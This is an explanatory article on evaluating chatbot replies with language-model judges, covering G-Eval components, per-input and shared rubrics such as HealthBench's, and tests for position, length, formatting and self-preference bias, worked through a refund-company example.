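Averaging 20 answers did not improve G-Eval's overall result in this test. On SummEval, it raised the correlation for coherence from 0.454 to 0.526 but lowered the correlation for consistency from 0.571 to 0.470. With GPT-4, Liu and colleagues also found that averaging helped more with coherence and relevance than with consistency and fluency. Small differences in a consistency score may be mostly noise, because an article either supports a statement or doesn't, whereas coherence is a matter of degree.

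SEEval with one answer did better than G-Eval with 20. It also beat single-answer G-Eval on both collections with three other models, by 0.008 to 0.044. Wu and colleagues tested their own method on only two collections, but the result shows that a better prompt can make repeated sampling unnecessary.

One SEEval example shows why the explanations matter as well as the scores. SEEval gave a summary about a whale's migration 2 out of 5 for consistency, the same score people gave it. But its explanation described the summary as factually correct, and the only faults it listed were missing details, which fall under relevance in SummEval.

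### Judges that always reason

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning models the G-Eval prompts for SummEval and compared them with similar models that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason, had an average Kendall correlation with human ratings of 0.351, compared with 0.399 for V3. R1 did much better on consistency (0.565 against 0.331) but worse on the other three criteria.

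This pattern makes sense, because a judge can check a summary's claims against the article one by one, whereas there is less to reason through when judging fluency. But it didn't hold for every model. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o-mini on consistency (0.242 against 0.430) and better on coherence (0.482 against 0.321). These two models differ in more than reasoning, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about its effect than comparing R1 with V3.

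More reasoning didn't help with summaries either. o3-mini's average on SummEval stayed between 0.333 and 0.337 from the lowest effort setting to the highest. But when it judged English-to-German translations, its Pearson correlation with human scores rose from 0.471 at low effort to 0.577 at high effort. Larionov and colleagues used a different prompt for translation that asks the judge to find and classify individual errors.

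### What each part costs

The number of model calls is the simplest measure of cost. Suppose the refund company scores 1,000 replies on tone.

| Method | Calls for 1,000 replies | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 1,000 | None |
| Criterion and evaluation steps | 1,000, plus one to draft the steps | A longer prompt |
| The same, averaged over token probabilities | 1,000, plus one | A judge that returns the probabilities |
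| The same, averaged over 20 answers | 20,000, plus one | Longer waits or parallel calls |
| Criterion, with an analysis before each score | 1,000 | Longer answers |
| Criterion, averaged over 20 analyses | 20,000 | Longer answers and waits |

With four criteria, the company would make four times as many calls. Scoring all of SummEval on its four criteria takes 6,400 answers if the judge answers once per summary for each criterion, and 128,000 if it answers 20 times. Wu and colleagues report that G-Eval took about 45 hours to score SummEval on one criterion with 20 answers per summary, and about two hours with one answer.

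Twenty answers may be more than necessary. Chiang and Lee found that the results were fairly stable with five or more, and using five would cut the company's 20,000 calls to 5,000.

### Which parts to keep

These component tests used judge models from 2025 or earlier, so the gains may be larger or smaller with current models, which differ widely in how they respond to longer prompts.

Recent projects use the parts separately. *STELLAR-E* (2026) adapts G-Eval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one call per criterion, a scale of 1 to 10 and a temperature of 0. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) applies only the average over token probabilities to readability scores. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which studies how to combine score distributions, uses direct prompts that contain a criterion but no evaluation steps.

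A written criterion is always worth keeping because it needs no extra calls and is the only part that can specify what this company wants from a reply. Evaluation steps are worth keeping if they add something the criterion leaves out, such as an instruction to count how many times the customer has written. Steps that only repeat the criterion make the prompt longer for little benefit.

Averaging is a good choice for graded qualities such as tone when the judge returns token probabilities, because it then requires no extra calls. If averaging requires repeated calls, the company should first count how often its replies get the same score, because averaging helps little when few do. It is even less useful for a yes-or-no check, such as whether the reply reveals another customer's details.

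An analysis before the score is most useful when the judge has to check claims against a source. Small models may also need one for pairwise comparisons. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's test on MT-Bench pairs, the small judge Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without reasoning. When scoring one reply at a time, the company can ask for the score first and a short explanation afterwards. The explanation then can't narrow the score probabilities, but it is weak evidence that the score is right, because the judge can only justify the score it has already given.

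If the judge returns token probabilities, the company can therefore score the tone of each reply in a single call. If it doesn't, the company can score every reply once, then collect four more scores only for replies near the pass mark. If 100 of the 1,000 replies are that close, this takes 1,400 calls instead of 20,000.

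## Writing a rubric that fits the context

The tone criterion for the refund reply has to work for every customer, so it already includes the condition that if the customer has asked before, the reply should take account of that. A company that also handles recalls, disputed charges and the accounts of people who have died would need many more conditions. At some point it becomes simpler to write separate criteria for each message.

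### One rubric for every input or one for each

G-Eval uses a shared rubric, so nobody has to write a new one for each message. But a shared rubric has to stay general. It can require a reply to take account of earlier messages, but it can't include details specific to one conversation, such as that the company promised a customer money last Tuesday and the reply should admit the delay.

A per-input rubric can include such details, but someone has to write it. At ten minutes each, rubrics for a thousand messages take about 167 hours to write. Per-input rubrics therefore suit a fixed set of test messages that the company reuses for every new version of its chatbot, while live replies usually need a shared rubric. Per-input scores are also better for comparing two chatbots on the same messages than for comparing messages, because a 0.6 on one message may be harder to earn than a 0.8 on another.

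The best-known per-input rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test set that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and the model being tested writes the next response in each. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports 41,180 criteria for about 3,500 of the conversations, with a median of 12 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, a response gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

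A model grader decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned:

score = (points for all criteria met, including penalties) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a conversation has criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points and a penalty of 8. A response that meets the first two and incurs the penalty scores (7 + 5 − 8)/15, or 0.27. A single response can score below zero, but HealthBench limits a model's overall average to between 0 and 1.

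Each criterion also belongs to a category, so the points show where a system is weak. Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. The summaries earned 54.2% of the accuracy points but only 21.6% of the completeness points.

### How far the HealthBench grader agrees with physicians

HealthBench's original grader was GPT-4.1. The usual measure of its agreement with physicians is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". On a sample of 3,000 examples, Agnoli and colleagues obtained a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians and 0.681 between one physician and another. Physicians marked about 77% of responses as meeting the criterion, and a grader that guessed "met" at random 77% of the time would score about 0.50. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians as well as they agreed with each other, but physicians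 often disagreed.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines the 60,896 judgments behind this comparison, made by 186 of HealthBench's 262 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. All the judgments concern 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share, so they are only indirect evidence about the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

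Other test sets suggest that agreement on case-specific criteria is similar or slightly better. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical test set, reports a macro-F1 of 0.78 between GPT-5.1 and one group of physicians and 0.74 with another, over 82,500 decisions. In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench by Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), two physicians gave the same verdict in 75.6% of 911 cases.

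Some disagreement between raters comes from missing information. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, the odds that raters disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the uncertainty was medical. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so supplying it won't make raters unanimous. Human raters should still see the same context as the judge.

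A detailed rubric can also fit the wrong context. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, because a literal translation keeps the original country's drugs, guidelines and phone numbers. For example, a response that correctly tells a user in Japan to call 119 would fail a criterion that requires another country's ambulance number. The translated and adapted versions ranked 18 models similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82, but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the same material was graded twice. A company that reuses its rubric in a new market could therefore get a plausible ranking of its chatbots even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

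### Four items for an annoyed customer

The criterion "Suits an annoyed customer" is too vague for a yes-or-no check, but an evaluator can break it into smaller items. Here are four for the customer who has written three times, applied to this reply: "Thanks for reaching out! Your refund arrives on Friday. I'm sorry you have had to write three times."

| Item | Points | Met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
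| Gives the arrival date in the first two sentences | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Acknowledges that the customer has written before | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Explains what to do if the money doesn't arrive | 2 | No | 0 |
| Uses a cheerful stock phrase or tells the customer to be patient | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The total is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. Code still checks whether Friday is right. The developer can see from the table that deleting the first sentence raises the score to 0.8, which a single tone score of 0.4 would not show. No item requires an apology, so both support managers can accept the rubric.

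A perfect reply to a customer writing for the first time would score only 0.7 on these items, because there is no earlier message to acknowledge. A per-input rubric would leave out the second item. A shared rubric can keep it with a condition ("if the customer has written before"), provided the program also subtracts the item's 3 points from the maximum when the condition isn't met.

The items also miss a lot. The following reply meets the first three items and avoids the penalty, so it scores a perfect 1.0, but it is sarcastic and would infuriate most customers: "Your refund arrives on Friday. As you have now told us three times, you are waiting for it. If it isn't there by then, feel free to write a fourth time."

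Even medical rubrics written by experts have this weakness. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took model responses to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one error, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning, into a copy of each response. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and judged that about 80% could change a diagnosis or treatment. When the rubrics were used to score both versions, the most common result was a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, the original won 60% of the comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

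Question-specific criteria did only slightly better than shared ones (61% to 54%). A rubric item helps when it specifies the fact altered by the error. But few physicians would think to write an item to check for a hundredfold overdose of the right drug, and few support managers would think to write one to check for sarcasm.

How an evaluator divides the rubric into items also affects the total score. Suppose one item, worth 5 points, requires the reply to acknowledge the earlier messages and explain what to do if the money is late. A reply that does only one of these gets no points, but it would get some if they were separate items. If the item required either one instead of both, the same reply would get all 5.

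Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such combined items in HealthBench Professional, a related set of clinicians' conversations, and regraded the same responses. Splitting "at least one of" items lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points out of 100, and splitting "all of" items raised them by about 19. The ranking of six models stayed the same. They point out that the original wording may be what the physician intended. If either of two actions is enough, the item should stay whole.

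### Holistic scores, yes-or-no items and described levels

A holistic score can reflect sarcasm even if the rubric has no item for it, but it doesn't show which features of the text affected the score. Yes-or-no items are easier to inspect but don't capture differences of degree. Scoring each item on a scale can capture them, which suits qualities such as warmth.

Each level of a scale needs a description, and DeepEval lets users write one for each band of scores. For tone, 5 could mean that nothing in the reply is likely to irritate this customer, 3 that it has one lapse, such as a stock phrase, and 1 that it dismisses or blames the customer. The managers can then debate whether a 3 should pass. Without descriptions, how bad a 3 is depends on the judge model.

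Descriptions don't fully control the judge, though. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales without changing the descriptions, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. A judge that followed the descriptions would give an excellent answer a 1, which converts to 5 on the usual scale (6 − 1). They tested seven judges on five collections of outputs and repeated the normal scoring to see how often scores changed by chance.

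In 34 of the 35 combinations, reversing the scale changed more scores than repeating it did. Gemma-4-31B gave the same SummEval scores 97.7% of the time when scoring was repeated, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%, so most of its changes under reversal were ordinary variation. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to reversal, since the larger of two Qwen3.5 models was more sensitive than the smaller one on four of the five collections.

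Few evaluators would choose a reversed scale, and the judge's habit of treating 5 as good does no harm on a normal one. The result matters more to evaluators who write careful score descriptions and assume the judge relies on them alone. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging. A 4 on the normal scale and a 3 on the reversed scale, which converts to 3, would average 3.5. This doubles the number of calls, so it makes more sense as an occasional test than as a routine.

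### Who should write the criteria

People who know the work should choose the criteria and their weights, but a model can do much of the drafting. For the Japanese version of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 search official sources and propose a local version of each criterion. Specialists accepted 80.7% of the proposals and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Physicians had already chosen what to assess, so this shows that a model can adapt a good rubric, which is easier than creating one. The specialists were still needed for changes to a rubric's structure and point values.

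Rubrics that a model writes from scratch tend to be long and repetitive. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found that most rubrics in one collection had at least seven criteria. Randomly removing a few criteria before training a model to predict preferences changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They instead show a model a preferred answer and a rejected one, and have it quote the passages where the two differ and write criteria only for those differences. The refund company could do the same with pairs of replies its managers have ranked.

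Human ratings can also supply the criteria. *HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2025) starts with summaries of research on the quality being judged and 30 texts that people have rated. A model proposes reasons for the ratings, such as "engaging stories have an original premise", and turns each into a scale from 1 to 5. The procedure tests the scales on the 30 texts and keeps the five whose scores best match the human ratings. The judge then scores each new text on these five scales and averages the scores.

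HypoEval's correlations with human ratings were about 12% higher than G-Eval's, averaged over summaries and stories. The table shows Spearman correlations for two highly subjective qualities of stories, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The two columns come from different collections.

| Method | Engagement | Likability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| G-Eval | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Yes-or-no checklist written by the model | 0.38 | 0.50 |
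| Five scales written without human ratings | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HypoEval | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The yes-or-no checklist did worst on engagement but twice as well as G-Eval on likability, so neither format is always better. Using human ratings made little difference on engagement but a large one on likability, perhaps because a model can predict what makes a story engaging more easily than what these particular readers enjoy. But with the same judge, HypoEval did worse than G-Eval on the consistency and fluency of SummEval summaries.

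Rating 30 replies would take a support manager perhaps an hour, and the company could reuse the resulting scales. In Li and colleagues' tests, scales from one collection worked almost as well on another of the same kind. But if the two managers rate the replies differently, the company first has to decide whose ratings to use, because averaging them could produce scales that reflect neither manager's judgement.

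### How reliably models check single items

A rubric item is useful only if the judge can tell whether a reply meets it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench to measure this. It contains 2,458 cases, each with a model's output, one item and a human verdict. About two thirds of the outputs are long research reports. The rest are records of AI agents working on code, which average 49,400 tokens.

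The metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met items that the judge correctly marks as met and the share of unmet items that it correctly marks as unmet. Guessing gives 50%. The table includes the human annotators' accuracy, measured against the final labels they reached by resolving their disagreements.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
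| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best models are about as accurate as people. Most of their remaining errors came from accepting partial evidence, such as treating "Thanks for your message" as acknowledgement that the customer had written three times, or from adding a requirement, such as requiring an apology when the item requires only acknowledgement. An evaluator can prevent some of these errors by adding an example of what counts and what doesn't.

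Accuracy would probably be lower on tone items such as "Sounds sincere", which resemble the items Peng and colleagues excluded. They removed items that depend on subjective preference, because annotators couldn't label them reproducibly, and kept items that resemble "Gives the date in the first two sentences".

They also tested batching and majority voting on a fifth of the cases. Batching, in which one call checks several items, made little difference for research reports, but with four or five items per call, every model became less accurate on the coding records, often by ten points or more. For majority voting, they asked the same judge several times and took the most frequent verdict. Three to five votes gave most of the benefit, since further votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

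The refund company would need 4,000 calls to check four items separately on 1,000 replies, or 12,000 with three votes per item. Batching all four items into one call per reply would take 1,000. Customer replies are short, so batching may lose little accuracy, but the company should first compare both methods on some of its own replies.

### When other items change the verdict

Batching can also change the verdict on an item depending on which other items are in the prompt, an effect that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. In the study, open models judged HealthBench responses twice, once with each item in a separate call and once with up to ten items together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both times on 88.7% of items, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of responses. Rerunning the same prompt with a different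 random seed gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so chance explains little of the change.

The 36% and 88.7% figures are consistent, although the first sounds worse. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 11.3% chance of changing, all ten stay the same about 30% of the time. A small chance of error on each item can therefore affect most totals, though often by only one item's points.

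Reordering the items or adding irrelevant ones can also expose interference. The study also trained models to give the same verdicts in both settings. This raised Qwen3-8B's share of fully matching results on scientific questions from 22% to 59%, but it did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. All the models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in the strongest current judges. Where the verdicts differ between settings, the separate ones could be wrong.

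### When the rubric gives away the verdict

The wording of a rubric item may push a judge towards a verdict regardless of the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone, without the conversation or the response. It predicted the verdicts better than chance on HealthBench and on a set of research questions.

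This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, so anyone could guess that most responses pass "recommends seeing a doctor" and fail "states the exact dose". Bagaria and colleagues ran two further tests to address this. In the first, they kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one response written to meet it and another written to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the response fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which changed the verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

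A good judge should come close to 100% in both tests. But the only judge tested was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the altered responses and criteria, some of which may not have been true opposites. The much higher accuracy on RuVerBench suggests that strong judges' verdicts do depend on the text being judged.

The refund company can easily repeat this test on any rubric by writing, for each item, one reply that clearly meets it and one that clearly doesn't. If the judge gives both the same verdict, the company should reword the item or use a different judge.

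### Requiring evidence for each score

When a judge has to quote the reply, a person or a program can check the quotes. In January 2026, Hong and colleagues introduced RULERS, which turns a written rubric into a checklist and uses it unchanged for every text in a task. RULERS divides each text into numbered passages. For each checklist item, the judge records 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites its evidence. The program then checks that the evidence meets the rules for that type of item. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts then converts the results to the human scale.

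The RULERS paper measures agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large differences most. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. On student essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS reached 0.71, compared with 0.46 for direct scoring. Converting the direct scores to the human scale in the same way raised agreement only to 0.54, so the checklist helped too.

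The evidence requirement itself raised agreement only slightly, by 0.02 to 0.05 on four collections, and on the essays the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Its main value is that a reviewer can see why a reply got its score. If the judge cites "Thanks for reaching out!" as evidence that the reply acknowledged the earlier messages, the error is obvious. Evidence works less well for omissions, because no passage shows that a reply never explains what to do if the money is late.

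A quotation also can't make up for a bad rubric item, since the sarcastic reply contains good evidence for every item it meets. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, noting that if the original rubric is vague or incomplete, the fixed version may be too.

### Whether taste can be itemised

Critics can object that checklists replace taste with whatever is easy to check. RuVerBench shows how this happens even when everyone is careful. When annotators disagree about an item such as "sounds sincere", the designers remove it, and the remaining items are reliable partly because they no longer cover sincerity. A developer who improves the chatbot against those items may end up with replies that give the date early and mention the earlier messages but sound impersonal. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that subjective qualities such as engagement may be fundamentally hard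 to divide into simple checks.

Their own results weaken the objection, because scales based on people's ratings matched readers' taste in stories better than a holistic score did. A holistic judge also relies on preferences that nobody wrote down. If it gives a reply 3.35 for tone, a manager who disagrees can only say that the number seems wrong.

A manager who disagrees with an explicit item can change it. When pairs of physicians reviewed the Japanese criteria, 65 of 1,020 were flagged by at least one reviewer, mostly for problems with structure, medical accuracy, wording or points. The team settled each case and published the record of changes. A support manager who sees the sarcastic reply score 1.0 can likewise add a fifth item that subtracts 6 points for mocking or blaming the customer, which lowers the reply's score to 0.4.

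Such corrections depend on someone noticing the failure. To find more failures, the company can keep a holistic tone score alongside the rubric items and have a person read the replies where the holistic and item scores disagree most. If the holistic judge detects sarcasm, this reply will show one of the largest disagreements.

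## Biases of model judges and how to test for them

A judge can apply a good rubric and still favour a reply for reasons outside the rubric, such as the reply's length or position in the prompt. Unlike random errors, these biases don't average out over many replies.

In most tests for bias, the evaluator changes one thing that shouldn't affect the verdict, keeps everything else the same and counts how often the verdict changes. Many of these tests need no human ratings, so the refund company can run them on its own messages.

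### Position in a pairwise comparison

To test for position bias, the evaluator runs each pair twice and swaps the two answers between runs. An unbiased judge picks the same answer both times.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by swapping the order of two answers and checking whether the judge's verdict stayed the same. They made the test deliberately hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which produced very similar answers. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, partly because of the label "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56%.

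Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues (2023) suspected that it came from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right, but they didn't test either idea. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for the conditions that make it worse, using over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges on 22 tasks. They repeated some prompts unchanged to check that the effect wasn't chance. The same judge could favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. The length of the answers had little influence, but the bias was much stronger when the two answers were close in quality.

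Researchers report position bias in two ways, and the results can differ widely for the same judge. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes with the order. The net lean is the distance between 50% and the share of all verdicts that go to the first position. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, choosing the first position both times for 15 pairs and the second position both times for 5. Its flip rate is 20%, but its net lean is (15 − 5)/200, or 5 percentage points. If those 20 pairs were split evenly between the two positions, the net lean would be zero and the flip rate would still be 20%.

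Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both lean and flip rate for models released up to March 2026, with the models' reasoning switched off. On MT-Bench, the lean of 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. They measured the flip rate for 16 of the judges, and the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers.

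Weak judges are still much less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

A judge that shows little position bias on one task may show more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of SummEval summaries for which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for only one.

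Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal this bias. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias and was also the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 between runs.

### What judging in both orders costs

Suppose the refund company compares two equally good versions of its chatbot on 100 messages. On 20 of them, the judge picks whichever reply comes first, and it splits the other 80 evenly. If the old version always comes first, it wins 60 to 40. Randomizing the order for each message requires no extra calls and decides those 20 verdicts by chance, so each version typically finishes within two or three wins of 50. Judging every pair in both orders takes 200 calls instead of 100, but if each version gets half a point whenever the two verdicts conflict, the result is exactly 50 to 50.

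Zheng and colleagues' rule of counting conflicting verdicts as ties works well if ties are a sensible outcome. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested this rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons where people could also vote for a tie. The rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%.

On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, the same rule of declaring a tie when verdicts conflict cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. One of the two conflicting verdicts on such a pair must be right, so judging once gives the correct answer about half the time, while a tie is always wrong. The 11-point loss would therefore be expected if about 22% of the verdicts changed with the order. The half-point rule avoids this loss on average, but the company still can't use it to determine which of two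 particular replies is better.

A stronger prompt reduces conflicts. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rule produced ties in 32.8% of comparisons with a minimal prompt, but in 12.5% when the prompt included a rubric and asked for step-by-step analysis.

### The order of scores and criteria

Position bias may affect pointwise scoring even though the judge sees only one answer at a time. A prompt that describes each score resembles a multiple-choice question, and the judge may favour a score because of its place in the list.

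In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave model judges five scores with descriptions, listed in ten different orders so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by the order would pick each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, picking it 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B picked the first and last each close to 20% of the time. All six judges they tested were open models.

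When one prompt asked for several scores, moving a criterion to a different position also changed its average score, by as much as 0.80 on a five-point scale. The original G-Eval avoids this problem because it uses a separate prompt for each criterion. If a prompt describes the scores one by one, as DeepEval's bands do, the order of those descriptions can still affect the result.

The refund company can test whether the order of the descriptions affects its tone scores by scoring the same replies with the descriptions listed from 1 to 5 and then from 5 to 1. Each description keeps its number, so a 5 still means that nothing in the reply is likely to irritate the customer.

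In the study by Xu and colleagues, telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, while giving it worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging scores over different orders worked best. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating a single order ten times gave only 8%.

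The improvement was clearest for strongly biased judges, so a company whose scores barely change in the test can skip the extra calls. Individual choices may still change, though. On 15% to 41% of prompts, averaging scores over ten orders instead of using only the usual order changed which of four answers scored highest. Some of these changes probably only broke ties, since a single order tends to give whole-number scores.

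### Longer answers

Verbosity bias can affect both pairwise comparisons and pointwise scores. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and inserted the reworded copy before the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list with no new information. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91% of the answers, and GPT-4 failed on 9%.

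*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes two explanations from earlier research for why longer answers score higher. Models trained to predict human preferences can learn length as a shortcut, giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra text doesn't help. Longer answers also tend to contain more information, and one analysis attributes most of their advantage to that.

A judge is right to prefer a longer answer if the extra information is useful, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. An evaluator needs to vary length and content separately to test for length bias.

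Soumik tested for length bias with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A model that judges only quality should prefer the unpadded answer in the first set and the complete answer in the second.

All five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of cases, but they differed in whether and how strongly they preferred padded answers to short ones. The share of padded answers each judge preferred minus the share of short ones was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. A model wrote the padding as "detail and elaboration", so some readers might have liked it.

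The refund company can build the same test from one good reply: "Your refund arrives on Friday. I'm sorry you have had to write three times." An evaluator makes a padded version by adding "This means that you will have your money on Friday." and a more useful version by adding "If it isn't there by Saturday, reply here and we will trace it." The judge scores all three versions in separate calls. The useful sentence should raise the score on a criterion for helpfulness, and the padding should not. Thirty replies edited this way would show whether the judge has a consistent preference.

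*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The company can use this measure if it already has human preferences for pairs of replies. A judge that is right 90% of the time on the first kind of pair and 70% on the second has a length bias of 0.20. People's own preference for longer answers doesn't distort this figure, because the measure treats their choices as correct in both groups.

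Judges' bias toward longer answers may have become smaller. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found, for every one, a correlation of less than 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers. They warn that they tried only one pairwise prompt. That is surprisingly low, because even a judge that rewarded only useful detail would usually show some correlation with length. The correlation is also weaker evidence than a test with padded answers.

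Evaluators can correct for length before or after judging. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes AdapAlpaca, which matches the lengths of the two answers before the judge compares them. A length-controlled win rate is calculated after judging and statistically estimates how often a system would win if both answers were equally long. Both methods can hide a real improvement, for example if the new chatbot's replies are longer because they explain what to do when the money is late.

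Formatting can bias judges more than length does. Soumik gave five model judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and four of them strongly preferred the markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The simplest remedy is to convert both answers to plain text before judging, unless the company wants to assess formatting too.

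### Text by the judge or its relatives

In the original G-Eval study, Liu and colleagues tested for self-preference bias. They took news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, which people had already compared in pairs, and had GPT-4 score each summary separately. On average, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher scores than the writers', even for the pairs in which people had preferred the writer's version. All the averages lay between 3.75 and 4 on a five-point scale, so the gaps were small.

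Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. High-quality summaries may be hard to tell apart. The human annotators' agreement was only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alternatively, the model may apply the same criteria when writing summaries as when judging them.

The low agreement among annotators makes it hard to say that GPT-4 was wrong. Other annotators might have sorted many of the pairs differently, so the group in which "people preferred the human summary" probably includes many human summaries that weren't better. GPT-4 was also judging text from an older, related model rather than its own.

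Xu and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, as well as that of closely related models. This would explain a preference for familiar text even if the judge does not recognise its own work, and it could apply to both pairwise and pointwise judging.

### Controlling for quality

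A model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The study had too little data to determine whether the differences were due to bias.

Later studies used questions with known answers and counted how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that couldn't solve a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it would sometimes choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and compared how often the judge chose each over the correct answer.

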